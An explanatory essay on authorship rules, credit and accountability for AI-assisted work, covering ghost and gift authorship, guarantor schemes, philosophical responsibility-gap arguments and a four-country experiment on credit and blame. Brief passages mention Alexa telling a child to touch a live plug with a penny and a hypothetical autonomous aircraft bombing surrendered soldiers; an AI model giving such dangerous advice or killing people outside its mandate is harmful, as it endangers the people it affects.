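# Authorship and Credit Rules and Who Answers for AI-Assisted Work

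## What a name on a work does

Authorship rules determine who may be named as a work's author. Scientific journals, academic conferences, open-source software projects, screenwriters' guilds and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, all have them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or proofs from patterns learned in data, has forced all of them to decide whether a machine can be an author. Nearly all have ruled that it cannot, and most also require a human to answer for whatever the machine produced. Such a policy is easy to write, but it is harder to tell whether it keeps an identifiable person responsible when a machine did most of the work. That depends partly on why people put names on works in the first place.

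A byline, the line naming a work's authors, serves two purposes. The first is to give credit, which means recognition, and often payment, for having made the work. Committees that decide on promotions, tenure, prizes and grants look at publications, so being left off a byline can end a researcher's career. The second is accountability. Readers learn who must answer complaints and may face blame, correction or penalty if the work is wrong or harmful. The Office of Research Integrity's *Authorship and Publication*, a chapter in a US government casebook for training researchers, notes that scientists could in principle publish everything anonymously and gives these two purposes as the reasons not to.

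Credit and accountability have different origins. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote traces accountability back to the Spanish Inquisition, which required books to carry their authors' names so that censors could pursue heretics. The idea that writers earn rights in a text by putting labor into it grew out of English legal battles over literary property in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Habgood-Coote counts five functions of authorship. Besides credit and accountability, a byline helps readers judge how far to trust a paper, sustains a market in reputation that motivates researchers, and supplies a speaker who stands behind the claims, as a person does in conversation. A speaker whose assertion is challenged has to defend it or take it back. This obligation is part of answerability, which means being both able and obliged to explain and defend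 what a work says. Philosophers distinguish more senses of responsibility, but credit, accountability and answerability are enough to describe how bylines go wrong.

A lone scholar does the research, writes it up and answers criticism of it, so nobody needs to separate these roles. Problems start when several people divide the work.

### Gift authors and ghost authors

A gift author, or honorary author, appears in the byline without having done enough of the work to justify it. Junior researchers sometimes add a senior name because a powerful colleague expects it or because a famous name gets a paper read. The recipient may not want the gift. In one of the casebook's training scenarios, a mentor discovers that he is an author of an article he never saw before publication. In another, a statistician who helped colleagues analyze their data accepts a place in the byline, and with it credit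 for the whole paper, although he can vouch for only a small part of it. He then finds himself under investigation for suspected fabrication, although he had no part in producing the data.

Gift authorship is common, though its exact rate is unknown. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) pooled surveys that asked researchers about one particular paper of theirs. In 11 surveys with 4,272 respondents, the surveyors first referred people to the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require a substantial contribution and a willingness to be accountable for the whole paper. In these surveys, 18% of respondents said that at least one co-author had not earned the place. The figure was 26% when respondents used their own idea of authorship, and 51% when they reported what their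 co-authors had done and the surveyors compared those tasks with the criteria. Many co-authors had evidently done something useful, such as finding the money or recruiting patients, that does not count as authorship under the criteria. Response rates were below half in nearly all the surveys, and Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

A ghost author does substantial work on a paper but is not named in it. The best evidence comes from drug trials. For *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007), Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained the protocols, or detailed plans, that companies had submitted to ethics committees in and around Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, and compared them with the published papers. They counted someone as a ghost if that person had written the protocol, run the statistical analysis or written the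 manuscript but was not named in the paper, even in the acknowledgments. They found evidence of ghosts in 33 of 44 trials (75%), and in 31 trials the ghosts they identified were statisticians. Five protocols named the person who wrote them, in each case a company employee. None of the five was named in the resulting publication, although one was supposed to be listed as an author according to the protocol.

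All 44 papers had clinicians as authors, and no protocol assigned them any of the data analysis. A reader who doubted the statistics would have written to people who, as far as the protocols show, had not done the analysis.

The sample is small, old and drawn from one commercial corner of medicine, so the 75% does not apply to research in general. *And the credit goes to …*, a study of social scientists, found ghost authors on only about 3.4% of 1,878 papers. The method of detection also matters. Earlier surveys that relied on authors' own reports found ghosts on 13% of articles in six medical journals and 11% of a set of systematic reviews. The papers differ, so method cannot explain the whole gap. But people who have left someone off a paper have reason not to report it, and the protocols let Gøtzsche and colleagues check without relying on them. The protocols served as a provenance record,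 the general name for drafts, version history or logs that show who or what produced each part of a work.

### Contributors and guarantors

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the American medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues, Yank and Emanuel, proposed that journals replace authors with contributors and guarantors. Richard Smith (1997) describes the scheme in *Authorship is dying*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, the British medical journal he edited. Everyone who had "added usefully to the work" would be a contributor. The contributors would meet, agree on a description of who had done what, and publish it, with those who had done most listed first. Each would be responsible for their own part. At least one would also be a guarantor, someone who had contributed substantially, had organized, overseen and double-checked the project, and was prepared to account for every part of it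 before and after publication.

The proposal lists contributors, who get credit for what they did, separately from guarantors, who answer for the work. A technician who collected most of the data can get full credit for that without having to defend the statistics, and a reader who finds a problem knows whom to ask. Smith offered the system to the *BMJ*'s contributors as an option. *The Lancet* had already adopted contributor lists but left out guarantors. Smith thought this was a mistake, because in too many cases of fraud nobody had accepted responsibility.

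Smith was unsure what a guarantor had to do. He asked whether anyone could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics, and whether a guarantor even needed to have worked on it. He suggested that perhaps the role could go to whoever had hired the researchers, who would be responsible in the way a government minister answers for a department without having done its work. Rennie's guarantor has looked at the work and says it is sound. Smith's minister can lose the job if the work is bad, which is a motive to run a careful department and gives the public someone to dismiss, but a reader cannot infer that anybody has checked a given page. Most policies that make a human answer for AI output have to settle somewhere between these two roles.

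Neither version replaced the author. Biomedical journals, as Habgood-Coote describes it, kept the byline and put a contribution statement and a guarantor at the end of the paper. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, later standardized the listing of contributions with 14 roles, including conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, supervision and writing the original draft. It came into general use in 2015 and became a US national standard in 2022. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* that 22.5% of the 2024 research papers whose full text they could search in one large database used CRediT.

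People disagree about whether CRediT helps with accountability. NISO, the standards body that hosts it, lists accountability on its *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* page among the things that contributor information can support. Habgood-Coote objects that the taxonomy covers credit but not responsibility. His argument is stronger, because although an investigator who suspects a calculation can look up who did the formal analysis, none of the 14 roles involves vouching for the whole paper. The closest is validation, the checking of results, and someone who takes that role has promised nothing about the rest of the paper. The roles have not changed since 2015. Hosseini and colleagues mention the growing use of AI in research among the developments since then, and say that the coordination and money for a revision are not currently available.

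Habgood-Coote's remedy goes further than Rennie's. He would split authorship into four roles: a contributor, who did some of the work; a writer; a spokesperson, who deals with criticism and decides about retraction; and a guarantor, who gives their word that the claims are true. He applied this scheme to his own paper, which has 41 contributors, including him. He alone fills the other three roles.

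Two of Habgood-Coote's examples show that the people who do the work need not be the ones who answer for it, and that sometimes perhaps no one can. Gaspard de Prony produced his large French tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions by hiring political refugees and unemployed hairdressers who, by his account, knew no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting. The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg maintain that de Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who set up the calculations, was the only author, since nobody else could vouch for the tables, defend them or revise them. Habgood-Coote thinks the workers deserve credit, but the tables still had someone to answer for them. A 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, many of whom had not read it. Huebner and colleagues argue that in such collaborations no single person has the overview that de Prony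 had, so no one can take responsibility. Habgood-Coote agrees that it may be impossible to find a guarantor in these cases. He sees three options: leave the role empty, make the researchers do more work until one of them can fill it, or let the collaboration fill it as a body.

### What generative AI changes

A person can now ask a generative AI system for a forty-page report, receive it in minutes, and sign it without having written or read it. This resembles the older arrangement, with the signer as gift author and the software in the role of ghost author. But the ghost author used to be a human, and a determined investigator could have found and questioned the statisticians who worked on the Copenhagen trials. When software did the work, there is no such person to question, so if the signer cannot explain it, perhaps no one can.

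Drug companies had to employ ghostwriters. An AI research agent, a generative AI system that carries out many steps of a research project with little human direction, can cheaply supply both the analysis and the prose to people with no staff.

De Prony is an encouraging precedent. He understood the method and knew what a correct table had to look like, so he could answer for work done by people who did not understand it. A mathematician who directs an AI system through a problem in her own field may be in much the same position. Someone who types a one-line request about a subject they have never studied is not, but their byline would look the same as hers.

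### The four questions

The rules, then, are meant to ensure that a work has a responsible human, meaning a named person who could check the work, can answer for it, and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Four questions help establish whether it has one. Suppose a manager at a consulting firm has a generative AI system write a report for a client, signs it without opening it, and sends it. The report cites a study that does not exist.

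The name on a work must belong to a person whom readers can identify, not to a company or a piece of software. Here that person is the manager, whose signature is on the cover.

*Could that person check the work?* The answer depends on whether the person had the knowledge, time and access to the material to do so, whether or not they did. The manager could have checked the citation, which takes a few minutes and no special training, so her failure to do it is plain negligence. If the report had rested on a statistical model she couldn't follow, or if she had been sent three hundred such reports that week, she could not have checked it, and her signature would have been worth nothing, however good her intentions.

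*Can they explain and correct it?* This is the question of answerability. The client calls to ask where the missing study came from and what the firm would recommend without it. The manager can withdraw the citation now that somebody has pointed it out, but she cannot explain how it got there or which conclusions depend on it, because she does not know what the conclusions are.

If the report is wrong, what happens to the manager who signed it depends on the client's contract, the firm's policy and whether anyone enforces either. She might lose her job, or the firm might refund part of the fee and let her sign the next one.

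## The argument that automation leaves no one responsible

The manager who signed a consulting report unread is an easy case because she could have read it. Philosophers have spent two decades on harder cases, in which a machine's output causes harm even though everyone involved acted reasonably. They call it a responsibility gap when no one can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He starts with ordinary devices. A manual, written or merely understood, sets out what the device will do, and whoever uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the result. If someone burns the house down with a candle, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to do that. In both cases responsibility goes to whoever had control. Machines that learn, Matthias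 argues, upset this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. Some learning machines act in ways that no manufacturer, programmer or operator can foresee or control.
3. So for some of the outcomes these machines cause, no one is responsible.
4. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
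5. So society will have to live with harm for which no one is responsible, or find a new way to deal with it.

Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, so a critic has to dispute either the claim about responsibility or the claim about machines.

Most of the paper defends the claim about machines. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle picked up the misleading experience on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting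 on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

The examples rely on a difference between conventional programs and machines that learn. Programmers who write every line of a program can explain and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numerical weights, and its makers find out what it will do mainly by testing it. If the machine also learns by trial and error while in use, its makers have to allow mistakes because they are part of how it learns.

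Generative AI fits only part of this description. Its makers cannot predict from the weights exactly what it will write. But a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it largely lacks the feature Matthias stresses most, which is learning during use.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an aircraft directed by an AI system that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices that they neither encouraged nor predicted. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not choose the target. The aircraft chose the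 target, but punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that machines ever will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, but who cannot bear responsibility themselves.

Sparrow's conclusion is stricter than that of Matthias, who expects society to keep its learning machines. Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy these weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. An error in an article usually matters much less, but the article's readers have the same kind of claim.

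One of Sparrow's side cases is closer to AI-assisted writing. Fighter pilots may come to rely on software that interprets radar data and shows them which aircraft are probably hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the software is wrong. A researcher who approves a conclusion based on an AI system's summary of two hundred papers is in a similar position, except that she usually has time to look at the papers.

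### Four gaps in one article

The argument so far has been about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people want several things from a responsible person and can lose each separately. They identify gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Their examples include self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and welfare offices, but all four gaps could occur in a single piece of writing. Suppose a doctor has an AI research agent write a review article on a blood-pressure drug and signs it. The article overstates the safe dose for patients with kidney disease, and some readers prescribe too much.

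A culpability gap exists when no one deserves blame because everyone has a legitimate excuse. Imagine that the agent combined data from forty trials and misread a column in one of them, and the patients were harmed as a result. The doctor had read the article closely and checked a sample of the trials against the originals, as a careful co-author would, but the sample contained no errors. The software company had warned its customers that the agent makes mistakes, and the journal's reviewers had done a normal review.

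Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think harm can leave no one responsible even without a machine that learns. Companies and bureaucracies have always been able to cause harm through many small contributions, none blameworthy alone, which scholars call the problem of many hands. AI lengthens the chain of contributors and makes parts of it harder to inspect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that people who can count on a good excuse have less reason to take care.

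Moral accountability, in their usage, is the duty to give one's reasons when asked, which is close to answerability. A colleague writes to the doctor to ask why the review left out three trials. The agent left them out, and she has no idea why. This gap can exist even if the dose is right and the article harms no one.

Officials owe explanations to the public as well as to the people they deal with. If a health ministry copies the dose into its guidelines, a patients' group may ask the ministry how it arrived at the number. If the ministry refers the group to the contractor that ran the agent, and the contractor won't disclose how its system works, there is a public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

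Active responsibility concerns the future and covers the duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. A gap opens when people do not realize they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. The doctor assumes the reviewers will catch any errors, the reviewers assume she has checked, and the software company considers checking its customers' job. Or she knows she should check, but her head of department wants six reviews by the end of the month.

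An authorship rule can help with active responsibility by making it clear to the signer in advance that checking is her job. It helps much less with a culpability gap, because it cannot give her knowledge she had no reasonable way to get.

More transparent software would not be enough either, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. A complex system may become intelligible only after the event, and only to a few experts with plenty of time, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to sign. They favor an approach called meaningful human control. It requires, among other things, that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person in the chain of design, development and use understands what the system can and cannot do and knows that others may legitimately hold her to account for it. This comes close to the idea of a responsible human but is weaker, because the doctor may know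 that AI agents misread tables and still be unable to find the misread table in this article.

### What a signer is responsible for

The word "responsible" can also describe different connections between a person and a piece of work. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argues that a complete theory of responsibility needs all three as separate conceptions. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability is about the character that someone's conduct reveals, answerability is about their judgment, and accountability is about their regard for others.

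Suppose the doctor's review also contains a contemptuous sentence about a rival's research. If she wrote it, the contempt is hers, and the rival can ask for her reasons and resent her for the insult. If the agent wrote it and she signed without reading, the sentence reveals nothing about her opinion of him, but it does show that she signs things she has not read and did not care enough about him or her other readers to look.

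Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments about what matters, including many unintentional omissions, since what people overlook tends to show what they think is important. She thinks what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others.

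Philosophers disagree deeply on this, but the disagreement changes little for the signer. On either account she is responsible for not reading the article, but the contempt is not hers. The distinction does help an editor charge her correctly, with putting her name to a text without knowing what it said rather than with insulting a colleague. The accountability that matters to journals is different, because a journal can penalize her without considering her character or her regard for anyone.

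### Denying the gap, or accepting it

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Cindy Friedman sorts responses to the argument into three groups. Some people doubt that technology creates a responsibility gap, some accept that it does but see little cause for concern, and others accept it and worry.

Daniel Tigard (2020) disagrees with both the pessimists who want to scale back or halt the use of AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the responsibility gap, because both assume that the gap exists. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* presents moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technological entities. This is plausible as a description of how people behave, since they already adjust their demands and reproaches to whomever they are dealing with, and some will do the same with machines.

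The idea that responsibility is flexible helps the reader of an article less. She can ask a chatbot why it cited a study that does not exist, and it will produce a reason, but nothing happens to the chatbot if the reason is false. The company behind it may retrain it, or may never hear of the complaint. However flexible responsibility turns out to be, at present a person or an organization still has to issue the correction and face the consequences of the mistake.

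Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there is a responsibility gap but find it tolerable. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society does not insist on finding someone to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that society should treat AI the same way, provided that its makers have kept the risk as low as is technically feasible and have not imposed it unfairly on particular people.

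The comparison with bridges requires an accepted standard of care, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled one for AI. They also distrust standards that engineers set for themselves, because experts can sincerely believe they did enough when the public would reasonably have expected more. Authors face the same problem. One person may think it reasonable to read an AI-written article through once, while another may think the author has to open every source and rerun the code. Until a field agrees on a standard, nobody can say whether the doctor who checked a sample of forty trials did enough.

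### Whoever uses the tool accepts the risk

The most natural reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to use the machine. That person controls whether it runs, even though she may not control what it does, and if she knows it is unreliable, she is either negligent or knowingly accepts the risk. Sparrow reports that armies reason this way about existing weapons, holding an officer who orders artillery fire responsible for shells that land off target. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree in some cases, such as a commander who deploys a system he knows to be unpredictable, or a car company manager who knowingly puts such a vehicle on a public road. They think both should have known better and can rightly be blamed.

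Sparrow objects that a weapon that picks its own targets differs from an inaccurate gun, because the officer would have to answer for a choice he did not make. The more independently the weapon acts, the less fair this becomes.

The objection is much weaker for writing. A weapon can choose and destroy a target within seconds, but an article has no effect until someone publishes it. Its author can read what an AI system has written, so she does not have to foresee it. She can then meet the condition in step 1 of the argument, since she can learn the relevant facts and choose not to publish. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers a similar solution, in which a human expert verifies each diagnosis and assumes responsibility for it. He dismisses this because the software is meant for places that have no expert. If every machine could have one, he writes, "nobody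 would need the machine in the first place."

The footnote overlooks that checking an AI-written article often takes less time than writing one, so people who are able to check it still have good reason to use the machine. But Matthias also gives two general reasons why people cannot supervise machines, and both apply to text in some circumstances. One is that machines work too fast. A reader can take her time over a single article, but a manager who receives three hundred reports in a week is no better placed to check them than an operator trying to follow sixteen elevators at once. The other is that the machine has information the operator lacks, as when a biologist asks an agent for a statistical analysis beyond her training.

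She may still be at fault, because she chose to publish something she knew she could not check. Her fault is then the decision to sign rather than the error itself, and this probably covers most bad AI-written work. It does not cover the doctor who checked competently and missed one misread column. Human collaborators make errors like that too, and a journal can correct the paper without punishing anyone.

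*Closing the Responsibility Gap*, a 2025 proposal, gives another reason to single out the author. When no one seems responsible for a bad outcome, it would assign responsibility first to people who had control over what led to it and expected to benefit personally. An author who has an AI agent write an article to lengthen her publication list meets both conditions. A junior employee who signs on her firm's instructions may meet neither, because the firm chose the tool and collects the fee.

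### Taking responsibility by signing

Some philosophers believe that people can close a responsibility gap by volunteering to answer for the outcome. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow with the idea of "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility for whatever military robots do, even without a causal link to their actions. An author who declares full responsibility for the contents of an AI-written paper makes a similar commitment.

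In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener returned to a related idea he had defended before, that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm caused by AI by declaring that they are. He means only that they can become answerable, or obliged to explain the harm, and not that they can volunteer for blame, which presupposes fault. If a commander was blameless when the robots ran amok, his earlier declaration does not make him guilty, and if he was at fault he deserved blame without it. But people can take on an obligation to explain, just as they take on obligations by making promises, and those who have been harmed have an interest in being owed an explanation. The volunteer must have been involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger's offer to answer for it would seem irrelevant or insulting to the victims.

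Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that some responsibility was there all along, drawing on an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He is not to blame, but he owes the family an answer, and he would disrespect them further if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.

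The bar for being answerable is low, and when a self-driving vehicle crashes, its engineers, testers, safety consultants and user may all meet it. Kiener concludes that AI leaves an abundance of answerable people rather than a responsibility gap. But the victims cannot realistically question them all, and singling out one or two would be arbitrary. Someone who steps forward solves this problem by giving others permission to hold her answerable.

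That is a good account of what a signature on AI-assisted work can do. The journal, the author and the model's makers all contributed to the wrong dose, and the reader can see from the author's name which of them has agreed to reply. Kiener begins his article with a case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Her parents could complain to the company, but no individual had put their name to the advice.

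Whether signing is enough depends on what answer the reader needs. For Kiener, the answer can be brief and simple. The driver may say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control, and sometimes he need only acknowledge what happened or apologize. That may be right for a bereaved family, who want to hear that he takes the death seriously. But a pharmacist who writes to ask where the dose came from wants evidence that she can act on, which an apology does not provide. By signing, the doctor can take on an obligation to explain the article, but signing does not help her understand it. She is fully answerable only if she also understands the article, or could come to understand it well enough to correct it.

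Consent is also a problem, because a promise made under pressure binds weakly, if at all, and many people sign things because their job requires it. Kiener accepts that an institution may make answerability a condition of holding a position, and authorship rules do something similar. He accepts this because the position holder owes only an explanation, so his argument does not support adding a ban or a dismissal.

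### The moral crumple zone

A rule that always assigns blame can assign it to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this danger the moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company that built it.

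Sparrow had seen the same danger for the officer. An army can insist that the officer is always responsible for the weapon, he writes, but only by sometimes holding him entirely responsible for acts he could not control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against scapegoating and point to the crash in which an Uber car in automated mode ran over a pedestrian. The sensing system had failed, but in their view the legal process focused on the operator in the car because it used a narrow notion of control. An operator who was not watching the road deserves some blame, but that does not mean the people who designed the car and put it on the road deserve none.

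Gift authorship could make someone a crumple zone long before AI, as it did the casebook's statistician, who is under investigation over his colleagues' data. With generative AI, a firm can set up this arrangement deliberately and at little cost. For example, a firm that sells AI-written market reports could pay a recent graduate to approve forty a day. Each report would carry a real person's name, and when one misled a client, the firm could dismiss the graduate and carry on as before. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only a signature, but not one that also required the signer to be able to check the work.

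Elish's warning does not excuse everyone who signs, and the manager with the unread report is not a crumple zone. An author who chose the topic, the tool and the submission date had a great deal of control, even if she had none over how the system wrote its sentences.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the whole debate maps onto older disputes about responsibility, and that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility rather than in the technology. One such dispute, over whether being responsible comes before the practice of holding people responsible or the other way round, directly affects what an authorship rule can achieve. If the practice comes first, a journal that expects signers to explain their AI-written text makes them answerable for it, provided they accept that expectation. If the facts about responsibility come first,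 the journal has only announced how it will treat signers, and those who had no control are as innocent as before.

### Deserving blame and being easy to find

A responsibility gap, in Matthias's sense, can exist even when everyone's name is on record. The lorry driver stops and gives the police his details, and the doctor who missed the misread column answers her email, so both are easy to find, but neither deserves blame.

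Someone can also be to blame when nobody can be reached to answer for the work. For example, someone might have an AI system write an article praising a useless drug, publish it under an invented name on a website with no address, and collect the advertising money. He knows what he is doing and deserves the blame, so there is no culpability gap, but a patient who takes the drug has nobody to write to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a milder form of this problem in government, where citizens may struggle to find out whom to contact about faulty data because so many organizations have handled it.

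Finding a person and deciding whether she deserves blame are problems that need different remedies. To find her, readers need a real name, a working address and perhaps an institution that confirms she exists. A journal or preprint server can require these from everyone with little effort. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew, what she could have checked and whether she tried. A rule about names cannot settle that in advance, so somebody at the journal has to investigate.

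## Why credit and blame come apart

The debate about responsibility gaps is mostly about harm, but AI systems also produce correct and useful articles, and the people who publish them may hope for recognition or a promotion. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that people earn credit and blame by different standards, and that generative AI makes this difference matter.

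Using generative AI makes credit harder to earn but leaves blame as easy to incur as before, a difference known as the credit–blame asymmetry. Someone who causes harm through recklessness or negligence can be blamed for it without having meant it, while credit for a good result takes effort, talent or some sacrifice. Suppose a person asks a chatbot for an article, glances over it and publishes it under her own name. She can be blamed for her carelessness if the article misleads people, but she has done little to earn praise if it is excellent.

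Credit and blame had different standards long before AI. A driver needs no talent to be at fault for running a red light, and nobody praises a driver for stopping at one. The difference seldom showed in writing because a competent article took work, so anyone who could be blamed for its errors had usually done enough to deserve credit for its merits, unless a ghostwriter had written it.

How much credit and blame differ depends on what the person did. Porsdam Mann and colleagues are discussing text that took little skill or effort, such as an exam paper written by ChatGPT. They suggest learning from the ethics of human enhancement, where philosophers ask how much credit athletes deserve for performances that technology made easier. A researcher who spends a month steering an AI system, throwing out drafts and checking sources has put effort into the result. Porsdam Mann and colleagues had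 ChatGPT produce a brainstorming document, drafted their own manuscript using some of its themes, and attached a record of this to their submission.

### Achievement gaps

Two members of the group, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, had already named the credit side of the problem the "achievement gap". It exists when work has a good result that no human can claim as an achievement, and it is the counterpart of a responsibility gap.

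Danaher and Nyholm weigh four things in judging an achievement: how valuable the result is; how far the person caused it other than by luck; how much effort, time or training they put in; and whether they acted voluntarily. A lottery winner causes her own wealth by buying the ticket, but only by luck. Someone who types one sentence into a chatbot and gets a brilliant essay is in a similar position. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did much more and can claim the program as their achievement. But in Danaher and Nyholm's view they cannot claim its winning moves, which the program itself generated.

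Danaher and Nyholm worry that automation will make work less meaningful by opening achievement gaps, in which people can claim less credit for what they produce. A professional who used to write reports may end up supervising software that writes them. She is still at fault when a report is wrong, but she can no longer take much pride in a good one. Scripter replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* by separating the weak claim that automation may open such gaps from the strong claim that it reduces people's possibilities for achievement overall. The strong claim is much harder to establish, because people may find new things to achieve with the time that machines save them. But a byline concerns a single work, and a researcher who achieves more over her career by using AI may still put her name to a paper that contains little she achieved.

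### The same blog post in four countries

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public shares this distinction with philosophers. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses in advance, and ran it between July and September 2023. After they excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks, 1,802 participants remained in the United States (463), the United Kingdom (448), China (603) and Singapore (288).

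Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, had a standard model such as ChatGPT write it from short prompts, or used a personalized model fine-tuned (trained further) on Robin's earlier writing. The post is full of either useful information that could help many people or disinformation that could harm them. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved for the outcome, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

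The table gives the differences between average ratings, in points on that scale. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant.

| Country | Credit: standard model compared with by hand | Credit: personalized compared with standard model | Blame: standard model compared with by hand | Blame: personalized compared with standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
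| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Singapore has no ratings for the handwritten post because a programming error showed those participants information about language models first.

Robin got less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand in all three countries with a full comparison. The difference was 0.59 to 0.96 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect by the usual conventions. Personalizing the model restored most of the lost credit. Robin still got 4 to 7 points less than for writing by hand, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But they were all in the same direction, and the Chinese one only narrowly missed significance, so the experiment does not show that people treat using a personalized model and writing by hand as equal.

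Blame changed much less. Participants blamed Robin about as much for using the personalized model as for using the standard one, except in China, where they blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalized model. That difference was no longer significant after Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience with language models, worries about AI replacing people and interest in new technology. More surprisingly, UK participants gave Robin both less credit and more blame for using AI than for writing the post by hand. Blame was 11 points higher with the standard model and 13 points higher with the personalized one.

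Earp and colleagues suggest that people may trace a personalized model's errors to faults in the user's own past work. This could explain the Chinese result but not the British one, since a standard model isn't tailored to Robin's writing. Perhaps the British participants thought that publishing a chatbot's text after a quick skim was careless in itself.

Average blame was also higher than average credit in every condition and country, but this is weak evidence for the asymmetry. The gap was there even when Robin wrote the post by hand, so AI did not create it, and Earp and colleagues warn that ratings on two different scales may not be comparable. The change in each rating when Robin used AI is better evidence.

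Robin is also careless in all six versions of the story, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge someone who checked an AI-written text thoroughly but missed one error, like the doctor with the misread column.

### One article written three ways

Suppose a pharmacist publishes an article on her website about keeping insulin cool in a heatwave. One of its tips helps hundreds of readers, but the article also gives a wrong figure for how long an opened pen lasts at room temperature. The text is word for word the same however she produced it, and she skims it once before publishing, as Robin did.

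If she wrote it by hand, she spent two evenings with the manufacturers' leaflets and copied the figure from the wrong one. She deserves both the credit for the tip and the blame for the figure. When a reader complains, she can go back to the leaflets, see how she made the mistake and correct the article.

With a standard model, she typed two sentences into a chatbot. She deserves a little credit for choosing a useful subject, but the tip came from the model. She only skimmed the text, so she would probably have published a worse tip just as readily. The reader whose insulin spoiled has the same complaint as before. If people judged her as they judged Robin, Americans would give her about 25 points less credit and roughly the same blame, and Britons would also give her about 11 points more blame. She is less able to answer the reader because she doesn't know where the figure came from.

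The third version uses a model fine-tuned on the leaflets she has written for patients over ten years. Most people would now give her back much of the credit. Whether she deserves it depends on where the tip came from, which they can't see and quite possibly she can't either. If it came from one of her old leaflets, she worked for it when she wrote that leaflet. If it came from the text the model was first trained on, she has no better claim to it than in the second version. One Singaporean participant in the experiment thought that Robin's personalized model drew on Robin's own work and was "not statistically derived from the masses," but a fine-tuned model draws on both the user's work and other people's.

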